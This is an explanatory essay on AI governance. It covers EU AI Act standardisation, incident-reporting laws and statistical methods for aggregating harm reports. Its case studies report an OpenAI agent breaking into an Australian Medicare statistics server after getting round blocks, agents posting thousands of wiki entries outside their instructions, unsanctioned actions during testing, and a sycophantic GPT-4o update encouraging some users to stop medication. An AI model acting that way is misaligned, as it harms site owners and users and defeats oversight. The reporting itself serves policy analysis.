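The European Union has made this connection between standards and law more formal. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set broad requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A product that meets the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can object if they think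 a standard does not satisfy those requirements.

Standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 for April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. These systems, which include hiring software, could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

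Only one of the standards, EN 18286, has legal effect so far. It describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to develop, document and maintain its AI products. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act. The presumption does not cover the act's other requirements.

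JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards, had 35 documents in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). They include drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, datasets and bias. The bias standard would matter most for the CV ranker. The rules for hiring software apply from 2 December 2027 whether or not that standard is ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that started selling a biased ranker earlier in 2027 and barely changed it might not be covered, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

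The Commission hasn't asked for any standards for general-purpose models, the kind most jailbreaks target. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### ISO/IEC's work on AI

The international committee on AI, known as SC 42, is further along: by July 2026 it had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more. One draft sets out what a report of an AI incident should contain. If SC 42 finishes it and developers adopt it, finders might no longer have to fill in several incompatible forms. Other documents cover testing AI systems and treating unwanted bias.

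The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes a management system for AI. Auditors can certify that a company follows it, and another ISO/IEC standard covers the auditors. But the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 couldn't be used to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, because its concept of risk and its overall aim were fundamentally different from the Act's. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A biased ranker that sells well and never leads to a lawsuit might be a small risk under ISO's definition and a large one under the EU's.

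### Procedures, numbers and values

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 can both be criticized for certifying a company's procedures instead of its results. An auditor can confirm that the company tests its ranker for bias every month and that a manager signs the report, even as the ranker keeps marking down the same applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as one of the first building blocks, with others to follow, so expecting it to do everything would be unfair. Procedures also matter for flaws nobody has found yet. But customers may treat a certificate as proof that the product is fair.

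Standards about results need numbers, and choosing the numbers is partly a political decision. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. For bias, the obvious way to meet these requirements is to specify a measure and perhaps a maximum gap. A vague standard won't settle whether the CV ranker complies, but writing a precise one means that a committee of experts decides how much unfairness the law tolerates. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a similar point when opening an inquiry into the process, saying that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

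The committee's membership therefore matters. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It admitted that it holds no official figures. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so outsiders can't check either claim.

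Even if the Commission's figure is right, counting experts doesn't measure their influence. A large company can pay several people to attend meetings for years. The EU does fund other groups to take part, including the consumer organisation ANEC (an average of €1.37 million a year) and the European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC (an average of €366,000 a year), but that money covers all their standards work, not just AI. Some of these groups also hold positions of power, with a small-business group chairing the working group on risk and quality management and ETUC leading the one on inclusiveness.

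Participants also agree not to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent when they use information from meetings. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting. The Commission later argued that a court ruling requiring public access to finished standards doesn't cover minutes and drafts, because these are not part of EU law. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, replied in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had left this question open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

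Confidentiality can help experts speak frankly, and the drafters need industry's knowledge. These are better reasons to keep individual remarks private than to hide who employs the people writing the rules.

### The cost of hurrying

European standards take an average of six years to develop. The European Commission has proposed reforms that would cut this to four and strengthen duties to include small firms and civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Even on a four-year schedule, a standard that named particular jailbreaks or testing tools would be out of date before it was published, which gives drafters another reason to write about procedures instead.

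To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some draft AI standards could skip the final vote if the public consultation produced a positive result. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) stresses that the consultation remains open to everyone. But when the two bodies skip the vote, they deal with comments from the consultation only in the next version of the standard. If a group points out a serious mistake in the bias standard, the standard could still gain legal force with the mistake in it.

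This weakens the best argument for standards bodies, which is that people with different interests get a chance to change the text before anyone has to follow it. The usual alternatives are for a regulator to write the technical rules, with less expertise, or for companies to write their own. The Commission can issue its own "common specifications" if a standard fails, but it had no plans to do so when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026.

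### A public body or an industry forum?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak rating framework about four months after Anthropic published its draft scale, while Europe needed more than three years for its first AI standard with legal effect. Public bodies can also be quick when the text is voluntary and they don't need agreement from dozens of countries. NIST and its partners published their ten practices five months after the workshop on AI incidents.

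An industry forum's bigger advantage is that its members have private evidence about jailbreaks. Its main weakness is that people affected by the models have no vote. Developers outside the forum may also refuse to use a standard that their competitors control.

A public body has to answer to more people, but also to the government of the day. NIST, for example, has been told to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. It currently lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it is unclear how much of its guidance on bias the revision will change. If the revision weakens that guidance, a company in Texas could do less about a biased model and still use the state's legal defence, without any new evidence about the harm.

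Governments can base rules on a privately owned standard. CISA used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for years, although FIRST, which owns CVSS, isn't a government body. But organisations that rely on those scores have a say in FIRST. The Frontier Model Forum would need a similarly broad membership before a regulator could reasonably depend on its ratings.

The choice of body may also depend on the type of flaw. The Forum is a sensible place to develop tests for dangerous jailbreaks, where secrecy is useful and technical evidence matters most. ISO/IEC or NIST would be better for standardizing what a flaw report contains, because finders and developers everywhere need to use the same fields. For the CV ranker, a standards body could specify how to measure the gap between groups and leave a legislature, regulator or court to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

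## Governing harms that no single flaw explains

Catalogues, bounties and severity scales all start with a flaw that somebody can describe. In several of the best-known AI failures of recent years, people first noticed harm, or what looked like harm, and then argued about whether the system had a flaw.

### The flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version's replies flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Dai, Raji and colleagues report in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that some users were encouraged to stop taking their medication.

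OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to launch the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it launched the update because it trusted the positive results. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial probably had the same weakness, since people who enjoy flattery will say they like a model that flatters them.

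Complaints spread on social media over the weekend. OpenAI changed the system instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. The repair was unusually complete for an AI failure because the behaviour had arrived in a single update and OpenAI still had the old version.

The users' posts were good evidence of what the model said but poor evidence of how it affected people. Some users had set out to provoke it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of harm. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the behaviour was a flaw by the company's own published standard. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In April the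 amount increased, and first users and then OpenAI judged it excessive, although no test result marked the point at which it became so.

OpenAI made every decision in this case, from the launch to the rollback. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely.

### Recommendations that people regretted

A ranking system can treat some people worse without any of them being able to tell. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla studied YouTube's recommendations using a browser extension, RegretsReporter, that let volunteers flag videos they regretted watching. Dai and colleagues report that the recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of the regretted videos, and that people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. Someone watching in Portuguese might have noticed a run of bad videos, but couldn't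 have known that English speakers saw fewer.

Mozilla's measure relied on a judgement about harm, because viewers decided for themselves what counted as a "regret". YouTube could reasonably object that people who install such an extension expect to find bad recommendations. This expectation would inflate the total more than it would distort the gap between languages, unless volunteers in different countries had different expectations.

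YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm, so outsiders would have to repeat the study to find out whether the problem was fixed. FairFare, a similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had a clearer result. People outside the companies could also act on its figures, which helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation.

### Dependence on a chatbot

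Emotional dependence develops over months, often with the user's enthusiastic consent. In a separate analysis of posts on ChatGPT's Reddit forum, Dai and other researchers found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Somebody monitoring the forum could have noticed this almost as it happened. But the posts can't show how common such use was among all ChatGPT users or whether the model caused it, and many of the people posting may have benefited.

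In spring 2025, other Reddit threads described severe mental health crises that seemed to develop out of conversations with ChatGPT, including what people called "spiritual delusions". Many had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. OpenAI responded much less decisively than it had to the sycophancy. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but they also suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter had given a rough count of how many people were affected by sycophancy. Reddit threads and magazine features mostly presented individual stories, which a company can more easily treat as exceptions.

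Even deciding what would count as a repair is difficult. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested at losing a model they had grown attached to, and OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. Withdrawing a model may do the most harm to the people who depend on it most. The users who protested would also have disagreed that their attachment was a flaw.

Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that any assessment of severity must distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. For example, if lonely people come to depend on a chatbot, it might help each of them a little and still leave their country with fewer friendships.

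### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency's site. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability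 on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public inbox for reports of security weaknesses. But a finder following coordinated disclosure is supposed to write to such an inbox. OpenAI's email described a vulnerability in the portal, which Services Australia had to repair, whereas the government wanted notice of an intrusion, for which OpenAI was responsible. Software security has separate procedures for reporting vulnerabilities and intrusions because the finder and the intruder are normally different parties.

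The direct harm seems to have been small. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Albanese's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data and no patient histories. But the agent had got around the blocks it met, and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk, called the breach a significant escalation from earlier incidents. Both could be right, because the minister was describing the leaked data and Chiodo was judging what the breach implied about such agents.

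Services Australia could fix the vulnerability in its server, and the responsible minister asked for the data to move to a better-protected site. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet improperly. These measures do not show that agents have stopped working around refusals.

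Governments can't rely on victims or developers alone to report incidents. Nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI reported it, and NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package library RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. Outside testers have found other incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models from the two companies.

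### Laws that start from harm

Several laws now require companies to report certain events to a public body, whether or not anyone has identified a flaw.

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline once the company knows | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027 |
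| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Serious incidents; the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for most other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
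| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | A national incident response team and ENISA | Reporting began on 11 September 2026 |

Article 73 of the AI Act is the only one of these rules that clearly covers a biased CV ranker, because discrimination in hiring can breach EU laws on fundamental rights. The company has to report once it establishes a link between its system and the breach, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so a company that never compares groups of applicants may never have to report. Article 73 would not cover YouTube's recommendations, because the Act does not list video recommendation as a high-risk use.

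SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It defines a critical safety incident as injury or death from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. None of the four cases clearly meets this definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover OpenAI's agent incidents, and he wants legislators to expand them.

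The Cyber Resilience Act is closest to ordinary software practice, and it puts the reporting duty on whoever made the vulnerable product. If the Medicare portal had been a commercial product on sale in Europe, its manufacturer, not OpenAI, would have had to report the exploited vulnerability. Even the manufacturer's duty is doubtful, because the Act defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and an agent that breaks in while looking for statistics may not be one.

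None of the four rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. OpenAI signed the code of practice, and if the breach counted as serious, a five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have passed more than three weeks before its email. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The AI Office might therefore have known about the intrusion weeks before Services Australia did.

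### Is a testing accident research?

The Medicare breach happened during an internal evaluation, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such accidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover an agent that escapes its limits during a test of an unreleased model.

One good reply is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on the live internet is in the real world. But the Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check compliance, which describes a planned trial better than an accident. Article 55 provides a stronger reply. It requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its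 sale and use. That duty would mean little if nothing that happened during development counted.

The exclusion is meant to leave laboratories free to experiment, which makes sense when an experiment can affect only the laboratory. But an agent that breaks into someone else's server does the same harm whether or not the model is on sale.

### Incidents that no rule covers

OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki in spring 2026. OpenAI knew about the posts for weeks before Reuters reported them in September. The company said it hadn't disclosed them because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in its research. The Next Web agrees that the event doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. No data leaked and nobody was hurt, but the posts showed agents acting outside their instructions on somebody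 else's website.

OpenAI published its own rules for such cases on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a possible case. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no deadline. A repeat of the Medicare breach would probably count as complex, so the framework sets no deadline for the kind of incident in which delay caused the most anger.

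Australia is planning firmer rules. In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies will have to report rogue models immediately. But the review only recommends that officials "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, and it creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). National standards due by the end of the year should give more detail, and companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

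According to the same article, the agent broke no current law, although Australia already prohibits computer intrusion. The police hadn't investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Intrusion offences generally depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI says it didn't intend what the agent did. The government is therefore considering an offence of failing to prevent such acts.

### What drug safety and aviation do differently

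A single report of a drug side effect proves very little, because people fall ill for many reasons after taking a medicine. Regulators therefore compare how often a problem appears across many reports with how often they would expect it by chance, and investigate if the difference is large.

In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. In 1999 it received 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Most became ill within a week of a dose. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October after further studies supported the link.

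This worked because, besides having the reports, officials knew roughly how many doses doctors had given and how common the obstruction normally was, and could start proper studies. Drug regulators can also require manufacturers to pass on reports, change a product's warnings or take it off the market. A regulator that wanted to monitor chatbots this way would need usage figures from developers and a rough estimate of how often comparable people who don't use chatbots have a crisis.

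Air-accident investigators, by contrast, usually have few events but a lot of evidence about each one. Aircraft must carry recorders, and the US National Transportation Safety Board can secure the wreckage and compel witnesses to hand over documents. The Board can't order anyone to act on its published conclusions, but the aviation regulator has to reply to its recommendations. US law also keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so that people have less reason to hide mistakes from it.

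The aviation industry also learns from errors that don't cause accidents. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than by the regulator. Crews report their errors in confidence, NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days.

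An aviation-style investigation would suit the Medicare breach, which was a distinct event that left detailed logs. An investigator would need the power to preserve those logs and read them without relying on OpenAI's summary. Australia's review was not independent of government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the departments that ran it included Services Australia, and the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Dependence and sycophancy are closer to the side effects of a drug, because each case is ambiguous and the pattern across cases is what matters.

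In aviation, one body can explain an accident and another can decide what to change, because nobody disputes that a crash is bad. Separating discovery from impact governance in this way is harder for drugs, because whether a side effect is acceptable depends on what the drug is for, and the same agency usually weighs both. Chatbots that comfort lonely people will probably also need a single body that investigates harms and weighs them against the benefits.

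### Aggregating individual reports

Dai and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI similar to VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. People affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences, and an administrator combines the reports over time and takes planned action when certain patterns appear. Dai and colleagues know of no mainstream AI reporting system that does all of this. Incident databases mostly collect news about many systems, and bug bounties usually deal with each report separately.

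The administrator could be the developer, a customer or an outsider. A hospital, for example, could collect doctors' corrections to an AI tool that writes up appointments, and might find that the tool makes mistakes with medicines patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors even if the supplier did nothing.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical methods for detecting when one group suffers more harm than others. Suppose rejected applicants can complain about the CV ranker. Let μ⁰ be the group's share of all applicants and μ its share of the complaints. The administrator chooses a factor β and tests whether μ is greater than βμ⁰. If the group makes up 20% of applicants and β is 1.5, the administrator tests whether it accounts for more than 30% of complaints.

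Complaints arrive one at a time, and an administrator who runs an ordinary test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. One of the methods avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against the assumption that the group is not over-represented. The gambler starts with £1 and, after each complaint, multiplies the money by

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

where x is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.35 and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share is 30% or less, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, however long the betting lasts. The chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is then at most 1 in 100. An administrator who tests ten groups at once and raises an alarm at £100 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising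 a false one. If the group really accounts for half the complaints, the alarm should come after roughly 67 of them. The published method also adjusts λ as evidence accumulates, which makes it faster.

An alarm shows only that a group complains a lot. To conclude that the group is also at higher risk of harm, the administrator has to assume a limit, b, on how much more readily it reports harm than the average. The group's risk is then at least β/b times the average. In the example, if the group reports at most 1.25 times as readily as the average, its risk is at least 1.2 times the average. If it might report twice as readily, the bound falls below the average, and the alarm no longer shows that the group is at higher risk. The administrator can't determine the true value of b from the complaints alone.

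The team tried the tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Studies confirmed only later that young men were at the highest risk. The comparison slightly favors the method, since someone first had to know to look for myocarditis.

Mortgage lending was a harder case. The researchers took data on 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated complaints from people who were refused a loan. With β at 1.2, the betting method flagged its first group after an average of about 400 to 640 complaints, depending on who was assumed to complain. With β at 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400. A faster but less rigorous test sometimes did badly. In one setting, where people with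 the weakest finances complained most, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above the norm.

The CV ranker case would probably be more like the mortgage case than the vaccine case. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, or whether they were well qualified. The administrator would also need to know the make-up of the whole applicant pool, and the employer holds that data. The test detects differences between groups, so it would miss a chatbot that made all its users equally dependent. An administrator might still detect this dependence by comparing reports from before and after an update.

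### Noise, cost, liability and secrecy

Dai and colleagues concede that reports can be noisy or malicious. Angry users could flood the system, as they already do with online reviews, and people who are badly affected may never hear of it. The researchers reply that administrators can check a sample of reports, estimate how reporting rates differ and design the form to discourage abuse. It is not yet known how well this would work for AI, and they say the only way to find out is to build such a system.

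Developers may still need reports from users and the people around them, even though they can already read the conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users respond. This method covers people who would never fill in a form, and could find failures too rare for testers to encounter. But a happy user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot, and a partner who notices isn't part of the conversation. The developer also decides what to do with the results and whether anyone else sees them.

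An independent administrator avoids that conflict but needs funding. Foundations fund many such projects, and several have closed, including UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay. The proposal doesn't firmly resolve this problem. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of regulating them, and a government could charge AI developers in the same way.

Fear of liability gives companies a reason to report little and late. Aviation addresses this by protecting honest reporters and keeping investigators' conclusions out of court, and Australia's planned protection for timely reports has a similar aim. OpenAI has told Australia's parliament that it would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach. Protection should cover the act of reporting, not the harm itself. Otherwise a company that discriminated against thousands of applicants could avoid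 compensating them by reporting it within 15 days.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a server could help somebody repeat the attack, and individual reports may contain private conversations. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and instead has the state publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. These summaries protect trade secrets and victims' privacy, but users may not be able to learn from them which chatbot to avoid. VAERS publishes individual reports that name the vaccine but not the patient, and a reporting system for AI could name the model in the same way.
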